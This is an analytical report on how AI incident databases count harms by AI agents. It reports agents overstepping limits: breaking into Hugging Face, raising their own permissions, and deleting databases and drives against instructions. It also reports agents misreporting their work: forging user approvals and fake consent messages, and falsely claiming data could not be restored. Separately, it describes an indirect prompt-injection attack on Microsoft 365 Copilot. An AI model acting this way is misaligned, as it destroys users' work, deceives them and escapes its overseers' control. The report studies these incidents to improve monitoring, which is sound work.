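In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database covers the break-in in one record, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. AIM has at least 11 entries that include the break-in: six from July, four from August and one from September. The first is the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), from 20 July.

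The monitor recorded later developments as separate incidents. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) covers a pause in testing. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) links the break-in to a new mode of OpenAI's coding tool. The September entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the break-in with a different incident. A simple chart of these entries by date would suggest that agents were still breaking into Hugging Face seven weeks later.

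One cause is the time window. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Another is the labelling. The models' published explanations mention a category for follow-up news, "complementary information", but an article about a follow-up usually retells the original harm. In November, for example, Australia announced an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. The explanation on the OECD page describes the regulator as a response, but the label is "incident" because harm had occurred, so the June breach appears in the figures for November.

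### How many entries are real incidents?

An older model did the labelling before November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that, on a test of 245 incidents and 94 similar non-incidents, the model had 89% precision (positive predictive value) and 90% recall (sensitivity). Those figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 non-incidents, or 29%. Incidents are much rarer in the news than in this test. If they made up a tenth of the candidates and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 26%. That estimate is probably too low, because the developers chose non-incidents that were hard to tell from incidents. The model did worse on details, with 76% precision for the level of harm and 57% for the type. The methodology page gives no accuracy figures for the language models that replaced it.

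A later study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough check on the whole collection. It compared AI incidents with companies' financial filings, pooling AIM with two curated databases, the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC. AIM's reports were screened for actual harm, and duplicates were merged. On 8 September 2026, when AIM had roughly 17,500 entries, this left 6,129 incidents from AIM and 2,872 from the other two. Some of the 2,872 were also in AIM, so AIM held between 6,129 and 9,001 distinct incidents after screening, or 35% to 51% of its entries.

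Much of the difference comes from hazards, which are not meant to be incidents. Earlier in the year, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. If that mix still held in September, about 11,100 entries were labelled as incidents, and between 55% and 81% of those were real and distinct. The rest included repeats and stories without a victim. On 9 July, AIM logged an anonymous Reddit post about mass layoffs as an incident, although the OECD described the information as "unverified" in its explanation.

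Far fewer entries are useful to someone interested only in agents. Of 35 entries dated 9–10 and 26–27 November, two concern agents that did something nobody wanted, namely the Australian breach and the deleted lecture notes. The OECD says it does not independently verify press reports, so users of AIM have to check the entries themselves.

### Coverage and speed

AIM reaches well beyond the English-speaking world, though its coverage may still be uneven. The 17 entries from 9–10 November on the OECD page come from 11 countries, including Serbia, Bulgaria and South Korea, and only three are American. For *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI incidents in the news, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) bought a Chinese collection of 2.98 million negative AI-related articles from a 27-month period, or about 3,600 a day. AIM analyses about 1,000 AI events a day for the whole world. The two figures are not directly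 comparable, because an event can contain many articles, but they suggest that a single feed might miss a lot in one language.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to meet the database's rules. If 60% of cases passed each stage (an invented figure), fewer than 5% would pass all six. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers get through most easily, while a leak from an agent on a home server might go undetected.

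AIM's sensitivity is therefore unknown and probably low. The OECD's *AI Incidents* says incidents in the media are likely to be "only a small subset" of the total.

AIM's greatest strength is its speed. It processes events that are one to four days old, whereas the AI Incident Database can take months to add a case. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days after it began, and AIM's first entry is dated four days after the disclosure. The dates within entries are less reliable. AIM's summary of a South Korean news story from November 2026 dates a surge in data breaches to "the first ten months of 2023", and the OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) is dated 11 May, but the outage happened on 11 June.

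### A framework for counting from both databases

Mengesha and colleagues, who include Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, propose a way to use such data despite their faults. The analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of indirect data and then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. Otherwise, the two trends give one of four results:

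| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Their main example is conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them. The researchers filtered AIM for these cases, then removed duplicates and "composite narratives", meaning stories about a general pattern rather than one event.

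| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Distinct cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The raw count greatly exaggerates the growth. Part of the jump may come from AIM's switch to language models in November 2024, near the end of the first period, although the OECD has been relabelling older entries. The smaller AI Incident Database had two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. AIM's extra volume did not produce extra cases here, though the comparison is not strict because the searches differed.

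Exposure tripled over the same period, from about 4 million relevant conversations to 12 million, so harm per conversation fell and the result was "mitigating". That result depends almost entirely on the failure rates that OpenAI published for its own models, and hardly at all on the incident databases. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's rates, so the fall in harm per conversation is simply the fall in those rates.

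The framework is better suited to annual reviews than to early warning. Mengesha and colleagues say it will not identify new ways harm arises and misses a spike that begins and ends within a single period. When they tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the result was "unclassifiable" because attackers don't reveal how often they try.

### Does an overcounting database still give a lower bound?

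Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many AI harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Whether this is right depends on how duplicates compare with missed cases. If a database catches a share *s* of true cases and makes *d* entries for each case it catches, then, leaving false reports aside:

entries ≤ true cases only if s × d ≤ 1

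In the chatbot example, AIM had about 26 matching entries for each distinct case in 2025. The raw count would be a safe lower bound only if AIM caught fewer than one case in 26, or about 4%. AIM almost certainly caught a smaller share than that of harmful conversations, which may number in the millions, but it may have caught a larger share of deaths, because they attract reporters and lawsuits.

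The argument that AIM's counts are a lower bound is weakest for spectacular events. Eleven AIM entries include the Hugging Face break-in, so that count is a lower bound on the number of such break-ins only if AIM missed at least ten others. Serious harms by agents are likely to be well covered and heavily duplicated, and an early-warning system most needs to count these harms correctly. Counts of hazards cannot give a lower bound on harm at all.

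Removing the duplicates, pattern stories and unverified claims leaves a lower bound on the number of cases, though it may be very low. Two lower bounds don't show whether the number rose or fell. At least one case in 2024 and at least three in 2025 would be compatible with a fall from 1,000 to 500. Mengesha and colleagues reply that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares periods. But AIM's biases are unlikely to be stable, because its duplicates multiply when a story stays in the news.

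## The Loss of Control Observatory's count of user posts

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on news, so they rarely contain mishaps that no journalist wrote about. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for those mishaps on X, where users post screenshots of AI systems that lied to them or ignored their instructions. At its busiest it has found ten or more cases a day, while the AI Incident Database adds fewer than two a day for AI harms of every kind. Counts that large can be compared from month to month, although they depend on what users choose to post as well as on what agents do.

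### Scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which means that an AI system does something its user or developer did not intend and hides it. In one case, Anthropic's Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, deleted files in the process, and then told the user that the user had approved the launch.

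Researchers had seen such behaviour mostly in laboratory tests, where a model may detect that it is being tested or play the part the experimenters appear to want. The Observatory tried to find out whether the behaviour also occurs in ordinary use.

The Observatory's count covers much more than scheming. "Scheming-related" behaviour includes anything that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help researchers understand it, so either misalignment or concealment is enough. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file to the disk. This broke a restriction, but Codex didn't hide it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't report how many of their incidents involve both misalignment and concealment, and they concede that scheming is hard to establish in any single case.

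The Observatory's name suggests more drastic incidents than those it counts. The researchers' introduction defines "loss of control" as a system operating outside any human's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They found no catastrophic incidents. But the Observatory now calls every scheming-related case a loss-of-control incident, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one recent example, an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class to get its user a place.

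### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The published data run from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They used more than 1,000 keywords for scheming alone, including variations on "reward hacking" and "without asking". The expressions of alarm include "yikes", "skynet" and several emoji.

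| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

A cheap language model screened the posts. It rated the risk signal in each one as none, low, medium or high, with instructions to choose the higher rating when in doubt. The paper describes the 183,420 posts that passed in the words that define "high", so the researchers may have dropped everything rated "medium". That category covers posts that describe specific and worrying behaviour with little evidence or context, and a hurried user might well report a real mishap that way.

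A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each surviving post, including the text in its screenshots, and scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers excluded laboratory experiments and tried to merge posts about the same event. Software first grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording was at least slightly similar. One famous case, an OpenClaw agent's deletion of a Meta manager's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts but counts as one incident.

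The software sometimes merged posts about different incidents and sometimes failed to merge posts about the same one. It combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, which a later check separated. That check covered only groups of three or more posts, so two similar accidents could still count as one. False merges become more likely as incidents become more common, which would make growth look slower than it is.

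The same check also split a group of five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the posts report the same deleted database, two are a report and a follow-up about one wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of several agents' mishaps. The database deletion also appears to be one that the press covered in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show how difficult it is to tell incidents apart even in a small group of posts. The paper calls this step "manual review", although its list of software names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

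### The score as a case definition

A post needs at least 5 points to count, so the scoring rubric serves as the case definition. The table paraphrases its upper half.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with some evidence, but the evidence is incomplete, the context unclear or an innocent explanation still plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence of apparent misalignment or concealment, which is more plausible than an innocent explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
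| 6 | Strong evidence, but of something limited, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of a planned series of actions or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

A post with incomplete evidence can score a 4 or a 5, depending on whether scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that its user wanted to keep. If the screenshot shows only the deletion and an apology, the agent may have misunderstood, and the post should score 4 at most. If the screenshot also shows that the user had forbidden deletions and that the agent looked for a way round the ban, a 5 is reasonable.

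Many decisions must have been close, because 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5. If a slightly stricter scorer had given half of those a 4, the total would have fallen from 698 to 440. However, the prompt encourages caution by instructing the model to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

In disease surveillance terms, posts that passed the screening are suspected cases, and those that scored 5 or more are probable cases. The scheme has no category for confirmed cases. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents but did not routinely contact the people who posted about them. They suggest doing so for uses that need more certainty.

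The score also combines the quality of the evidence with the severity of the behaviour. Health agencies normally assess these separately. For example, a laboratory result confirms that a patient has flu but does not indicate how ill the patient is. Under the Observatory's scoring, a clear screenshot of a minor act can get the same score as a less clear screenshot of a more serious one.

The definition is both too wide and too narrow for warning of harm from agents. It includes chatbots that invent payment confirmations, even though such a chatbot may take no action. It excludes most ordinary errors and most cases in which an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions. Both can do serious damage, and a user who loses files suffers the same loss whether the agent schemed or made a mistake.

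### What 52 posts can establish

To choose a model for the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts, and nine models scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, which is "substantial" by a common convention. Of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77, and it gave nearly the same ratings on each run.

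These results show that the model ranks posts much as experts do. They don't show that it is better than an expert, because a consensus of two people is less erratic than either person alone, which makes it easier to match. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also picked the best of nine models and reported its result on the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate its agreement with the experts. More importantly for the count, squaring the gaps gives small disagreements very little weight. A difference between 4 and 5 counts 1, while a difference between 0 and 9 counts 81, so a model could score well on this test and still be unreliable at the cutoff for counting a post as an incident.

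The test can't establish the positive predictive value either. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour they were interested in, whereas only about one in 200 screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model had wrongly passed 0.2% of the screened posts, about 365 of the 895 (41%) would be false positives. A sample of 52 is far too small to detect an error rate of 0.2%.

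The largest gap is that the paper reports no check on how many of the 3,208,530 posts discarded by the screening model described true cases. If only one in 4,000 did, the model discarded about 800 genuine reports, nearly as many as the 895 that the pipeline kept. To estimate the screening model's sensitivity, the Observatory could have the stronger model score a random sample of the discarded posts. At one case in 4,000, a sample of 12,000 posts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and that is far fewer than the 183,420 posts the stronger model has already scored.

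### Why did the count grow fivefold?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. Chance can't explain a rise of that size. Increased discussion of the subject can't explain all of it either, because posts that passed the screening grew only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450. Negative posts about AI in general grew even less, from 151,683 to 192,479.

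Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the daily counts, which gave an increase of about 47% a month. When they held both kinds of post volume constant, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month. Over the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, the adjusted rate gives a 2.6-fold rise, compared with 4.8-fold without the adjustment. Roughly, a good part of the increase coincided with more posting, and the rest came from a higher share of posts with credible evidence.

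That higher share still has several possible causes. The number of incidents in the data is the product of how many times people run agents, how often a run goes wrong in the relevant way, how often the user notices and posts proof, and how often the pipeline picks up the post. If the first three each rose by 70%, the count would go up 4.9-fold. The volume of posts about scheming is a poor stand-in for the number of runs, since most of those posts don't document an incident. During the winter many programmers may have moved from asking chatbots questions to letting agents work on their files. That would have produced more screenshots of agents overstepping even if no model had become worse.

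Subtracting the first and last periods from the total leaves 314 incidents for the 88 days in between, or 3.6 a day. The daily rate rose from 2.0 to 3.6 and then jumped to 10.0. New products are an obvious possible cause, and the paper lists several released in February, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also lists four released in November, among them Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenClaw, and no comparable jump followed in the winter months. New agents may take time to find users, and OpenClaw in particular became popular later.

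Public attention could also have contributed to the jump. The two best-known incidents in the data, the deleted emails and an OpenClaw agent's public attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, both happened in February. The attack received the only score of 8. Merging repeated posts about a famous case stops them from inflating the count, but it can't remove the effect of the publicity on what other users post.

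The researchers list more capable models, wider use, changed reporting habits and changed behaviour as possible causes of the rise, and say that their method can't reliably track how prone models are to scheme. Wider use alone is enough to explain the rise. A rise caused by wider use would still matter for preventing harm, because more runs at a constant failure rate mean more damage, but it would call for a different response than a sudden deterioration in a particular model.

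### The record in July

The Observatory released its July count of just over 300 incidents in late August 2026. The News International's headline, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026), called this a record, although the paper had already reported 319 incidents for February and March.

The counting periods explain the difference. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives the exact figures. The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July and 158 in June, but the record is for the 30 days up to 7 August, when it counted 338, or 11.3 a day. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. The paper's last "month" had 32 days, so its 319 incidents come to 10.0 a day, slightly more than July's 9.9. The figures are consistent without any change of method, and the press accounts do not mention one. However, they also do not say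 whether the Observatory still uses the same model and search terms as in March.

| Period | Incidents | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025–8 February 2026 | 314 | 88 | 3.6 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 32 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 30 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 31 | 9.9 |
| 9 July–7 August 2026 | 338 | 30 | 11.3 |

The full series of figures is less alarming than the headlines. The rate nearly doubled in July, but it had fallen to about half its March peak by June, so the new record is only 8% above the old one. If the winter's growth of 47% a month had continued, the Observatory would have been finding nearly 70 incidents a day by late July.

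The count halved between March and June, but people are unlikely to have halved their use of agents that spring. Developers may have fixed some of the worst faults, users may have tired of posting about mishaps that no longer surprised anyone, or a change in what the Observatory could collect from X may have lowered the count. Since something other than the amount of use can evidently halve the count within about three months, a doubling in one month is weak evidence that agents have become more dangerous.

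In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drew complaints about deleted files, so the number of true cases could have risen. News of the break-in at Hugging Face also put misbehaving agents in the headlines that month, which could have made more people inclined to report incidents. A breakdown of the July incidents by model would help to separate these effects. The Observatory should be able to produce one, since its scoring model records which AI systems each post mentions.

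### Are the incidents becoming more severe?

The Observatory also reported that a growing proportion of incidents fell into its higher severity classes because of the deception or misalignment involved. Neither The News International nor Eastern Eye gives a figure for this. In examples from the August release, according to IT之家, agents inserted fake user messages into conversations to simulate consent, and one imitated its user's writing style to invent an order to delete a directory of source code. The winter data already included the forged approval for the website launch, so this kind of deception wasn't new by August.

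In the winter data, which run to 12 March and provide a baseline, 26% of incidents scored 6 or more, and 4% scored 7 or more. If "severity" means this score, a higher share of high-scoring incidents in the summer could reflect clearer screenshots as easily as worse behaviour, because both raise the score. The scoring model also rates misalignment and concealment separately, from "none" to "very high". The monthly share of incidents at each of those ratings would be better evidence of a change in behaviour, especially if experts rechecked a sample from each period without knowing the dates.

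The pipeline rates harm separately from severity, on a scale that goes up to "catastrophic", but the paper describes the harms in words and doesn't report how many incidents reached each level. Most of the harms were minor or reversible. In one exception, Google's coding agent Antigravity responded to an instruction to clear a cache by erasing a whole drive, including years of photographs and client work. In another, an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum.

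Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding may explain those of these cases with the worst losses better than scheming does. In their data, the cases with the worst losses were therefore not the ones with the best evidence of scheming, so a trend in losses can't be used to infer a trend in scheming, or vice versa. In August, the Observatory still said that most incidents had not caused significant harm.

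### How the Observatory measures up

*Sensitivity.* The Observatory finds many cases that the news databases don't have. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database captured "only a small fraction" of their incidents, but they don't give a number or a list of matches. The sizes of the two collections make the claim believable. Atherton reported 109 new entries of all kinds for February to April 2026, while the Observatory found 319 incidents in 32 days of that period. The Observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July, while Atherton put 11 entries from May to July in the group that includes agents.

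Part of this gap comes from the AI Incident Database's narrower rules, which would probably exclude Codex writing one forbidden file. The two archives cover partly different events, so a low overlap doesn't by itself mean that the AI Incident Database missed incidents that met its rules.

The Observatory's sensitivity is unknown. A case reaches its data only if a user notices the problem and posts about it on X with an image or a chat link, using one of the search terms, which are in English apart from the emoji. The better an agent conceals what it has done, the less likely its user is to notice, so the method is weakest at detecting the behaviour that motivated the project. The researchers expect the true number of cases to be much higher than their count and say that only developers' internal data could show how much higher.

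*Representativeness.* According to Eastern Eye, software developers using AI at work posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. The Observatory can therefore monitor coding agents reasonably well, but it is a poor source on agents in hospitals, schools or government offices. Its coverage of programmers is also uneven, because a freelancer can post a screenshot of a ruined project, while a bank employee may lose their job for doing so. The data do include an internal agent at Amazon Web Services that deleted and rebuilt a computing environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A smaller accident inside the company would probably not have become public.

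The researchers reply that posts should be one signal among several. They propose adding Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub, and checking the results against laboratory tests, reports to regulators and developers' own monitoring. Adding these platforms would cover more people, but they also have many programmers, and neither solves the problem of confidentiality.

Faked screenshots are a risk because anyone can edit an image, or coax a model into saying something shocking and crop out the request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues prompt the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible stories. They also prefer links to shared chats, which they consider impossible to doctor, but these links exist only for chatbot conversations, so most evidence about agents has to come from screenshots. A forger who invents a modest, plausible mishap would probably get past the model.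 The researchers accept that some fakes may remain and compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Those reports are useful together even though no single one is fully reliable.

The comparison is fair for discovering a new type of problem, because several people are unlikely to invent the same unusual behaviour independently. It is less reassuring for tracking trends, because publicity can increase the number of fake reports as well as honest ones. Asking a random sample of posters for their logs would resolve much of the doubt about how many reports are genuine. If 80 of 100 sampled incidents proved genuine, the share among all reported incidents would probably lie between 71% and 87%.

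*Timeliness.* Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a post can reveal an incident within minutes, while the EU's AI Act allows companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious one. The results have taken longer to reach the public. Collection for the paper ended on 12 March, and the first news coverage appears to date from 27 March, when the OECD's monitor logged a story about hundreds of such cases under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The July figures came out on 28 August, four weeks after the month ended, while the American flu network takes about a week.

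The Observatory's staff may see a rise long before they announce it. But the paper gives no alarm threshold and no record of past alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone would have acted on the February jump while it was happening. The existing data could support a weekly figure with a baseline like the flu network's, but setting that baseline would require a longer run of stable data. A threshold two standard deviations above a winter average of two to four incidents a day would have been exceeded for much of the year.

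## The Agent Incident Registry and the difference between harm and demonstration

The Agent Incident Registry is a public catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents that records whether each event harmed anyone. The Loss of Control Observatory's score can't show this, because it combines the strength of the evidence with the severity of the behaviour. Separating harm from demonstration matters for early warning because nearly six in ten of the registry's records are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, which show what could go wrong and rarely involve a victim.

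### How an event gets in

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on a search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, which produced 602 candidates. A curator reviewed every likely match and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

Each record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a quoted sentence from it that establishes the event. The team excluded 52 leads that failed this test from all the statistics. The rule keeps out rumours, but meeting it proves only that a source made the claim. A user's invented story about a deleted folder could still qualify if a news site repeated it.

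The registry covers agents built on generative AI as well as autonomous physical machines, such as self-driving cars. To be included, an event must involve something specific to agents, such as the use of tools or delegated authority. The registry therefore excludes deepfakes, biased outputs, disputes over training data and most chatbot "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). A whole attack campaign gets one record however many victims it has, so the number of records can stay the same while the damage grows.

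The researchers have a commercial interest because they work at Anaconda, a software company that sells agent-security products. On 4 August 2026, Anaconda (2026) announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security firm that hosts the registry, and said that Enkrypt's scans had found vulnerabilities in 73% of 25,000 servers that supply tools to agents. Kumar and colleagues disclose the conflict. Their main finding, that most disclosed vulnerabilities have no known victim, does not obviously help sales. Their criticism of existing security tests serves their interests better, because they are using the registry to develop their own testing method.

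### A deleted database and a hidden instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language instructions. Its agent deleted his live database after he had told it not to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

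Kumar and colleagues classify this as realised harm, which means that a real party suffered a real consequence. The label is fair, because Lemkin lost his data for a time and had to repair the damage. But a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a temporary loss of data from the permanent loss of a company's records. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes Lemkin's temporary loss as "permanent". The registry has a field for reversibility, but so few sources give the necessary details that the researchers could not use it.

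The other case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search its user's emails and files. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email while helping its user, it would follow those instructions and pass internal data to the attacker, without the user clicking on the email. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection.

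Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Kumar and colleagues therefore class the event as a demonstrated capability, meaning that nobody has documented any harm, although a paper about the flaw calls it a "real-world" exploit in its title. In the last step of the attack, Copilot hid where its instructions had come from, so a victim might not have noticed anything.

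*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), by contrast, includes only cases in which the agent caused an actual failure or harm, so it would leave out the Copilot flaw. Keeping such cases under a separate label is more useful for early warning, because attackers may later exploit a demonstrated flaw.

### The registry's labels

Besides harm, the registry records who acted and how the event came to light. In 380 of the 487 records, the agent itself acted. In 69, the AI system was the target, for example because it exposed data, and in 36, a person acted on what the system had produced. The remaining two are security tests that only drew a response from a model.

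The table shows the four ways in which events came to light, for the full catalogue.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The first two groups together have 179 harmful events among 202 records, and the last two have 5 among 285. In one of those five events, a researcher's code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

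One curator made or approved the first set of labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. This is a good way to catch slips and missing entries, but it can't show whether the definitions are clear enough for two people to apply them in the same way, because a checker who sees "agent acted" already on the form tends to keep it unless there is a reason to object. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement score. The Observatory's two experts rated posts independently, so their agreement score does measure how consistently they applied the definitions. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* website, a rule engine classifies records before a curator reviews them, so for some labels neither person may have started from a blank form.

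It is often hard to tell who acted, and the curators marked 113 records as debatable on this point. Under the existing labels, 33% of the records in which the agent acted involve harm. Resolving the debatable cases differently could put that share anywhere from 27% to 42%. This range doesn't account for labelling mistakes that nobody flagged. A third person could estimate how common those are by labelling a random hundred records without seeing the existing labels.

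### Why 24% is not a measure of risk

Kumar and colleagues base their main result on the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, excluding cars and robots. Of the 336, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This percentage depends mainly on how much security researchers publish, so it does not show that about a quarter of agent failures hurt someone.

The 336 records consist of 94 attacks and failures in the field, of which 78 did harm (83%), and 242 disclosures and demonstrations, of which 3 did (1.2%). The overall figure is an average of these two rates, weighted by the size of each group:

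harm share = (94 / 336) × 83% + (242 / 336) × 1.2% = 24%

Suppose that nothing changes in the field, but researchers publish twice or half as many findings, with the same 1.2% rate of harm.

| | Field records | Disclosures and demonstrations | With harm | Harm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry as it stands | 94 | 242 | 81 | 24% |
| Researchers publish twice as much | 94 | 484 | 84 | 15% |
| Researchers publish half as much | 94 | 121 | about 80 | 37% |

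Attacks and accidents in the field do the same amount of harm in every row, but the share falls when security researchers produce more demonstrations and rises when they produce fewer, so it would be a misleading alarm. Counting harmful field events directly would avoid this problem, though the count would still lack a denominator.

A few publishers strongly influence the harm share. The largest source, the independent security-research site Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. Without it, the harm share rises to 31% (81 of 261). Without the ten largest sources, it reaches 40% (67 of 166). Kumar and colleagues repeatedly resampled the records in blocks by source, which gave a range of 15% to 38%. That is about two and a half times as wide as the 20% to 29% they get by treating every record as independent.

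The registry's records are not representative of all incidents. According to its website, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." A company with a good disclosure programme will have more records than a careless competitor that discloses nothing. The team also searched in English and did not record where events took place, so nobody can tell from the registry which countries it misses.

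### Do more autonomous agents do more harm?

The harm share rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but the detailed figures suggest a less alarming explanation.

| Autonomy shown in the event | All records | With harm | Field records | Field records with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 |
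| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 |

At every level of autonomy, most events in the field records did harm. The overall share of harmful events differs between levels mainly because field events make up more than half of the records for fully autonomous systems but only 8% for assistants. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level had the same mix of sources, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

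That adjustment doesn't show that autonomy is safe, either. If fully autonomous agents went wrong more often, they would produce more field events, and the adjustment would remove a real effect. But the same pattern would appear if security researchers preferred to probe assistants like Copilot. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the number of runs at each level of autonomy.

The autonomy labels add to the difficulty because they describe what the system did during the incident rather than what it was built to do. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because, while working on a task Lemkin had given it, it issued several consequential commands without approval for each. An agent that stops early to ask a question may therefore get a lower autonomy label, and it is also less likely to have done any damage.

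### Failures without an attacker

In 92 records, nobody attacked or tricked the system, and 87 of those events did harm. Kumar and colleagues compare these records with InjecAgent, a test of how well AI agents resist manipulation. InjecAgent combines 17 tools a user might employ with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Every case hides an attacker's instruction in the material a tool returns, so an agent could pass all of them and still do harm that involves no attacker, such as deleting Lemkin's database.

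The figure of 92 overstates the gap for software agents. It includes 44 events with cars, robots and similar machines, which InjecAgent was not designed to test, and ten in which the agent was not the one that acted. That leaves 38 failures by generative agents, 34 of them harmful. InjecAgent is also only one test, chosen as an example, and it was designed to study prompt injection.

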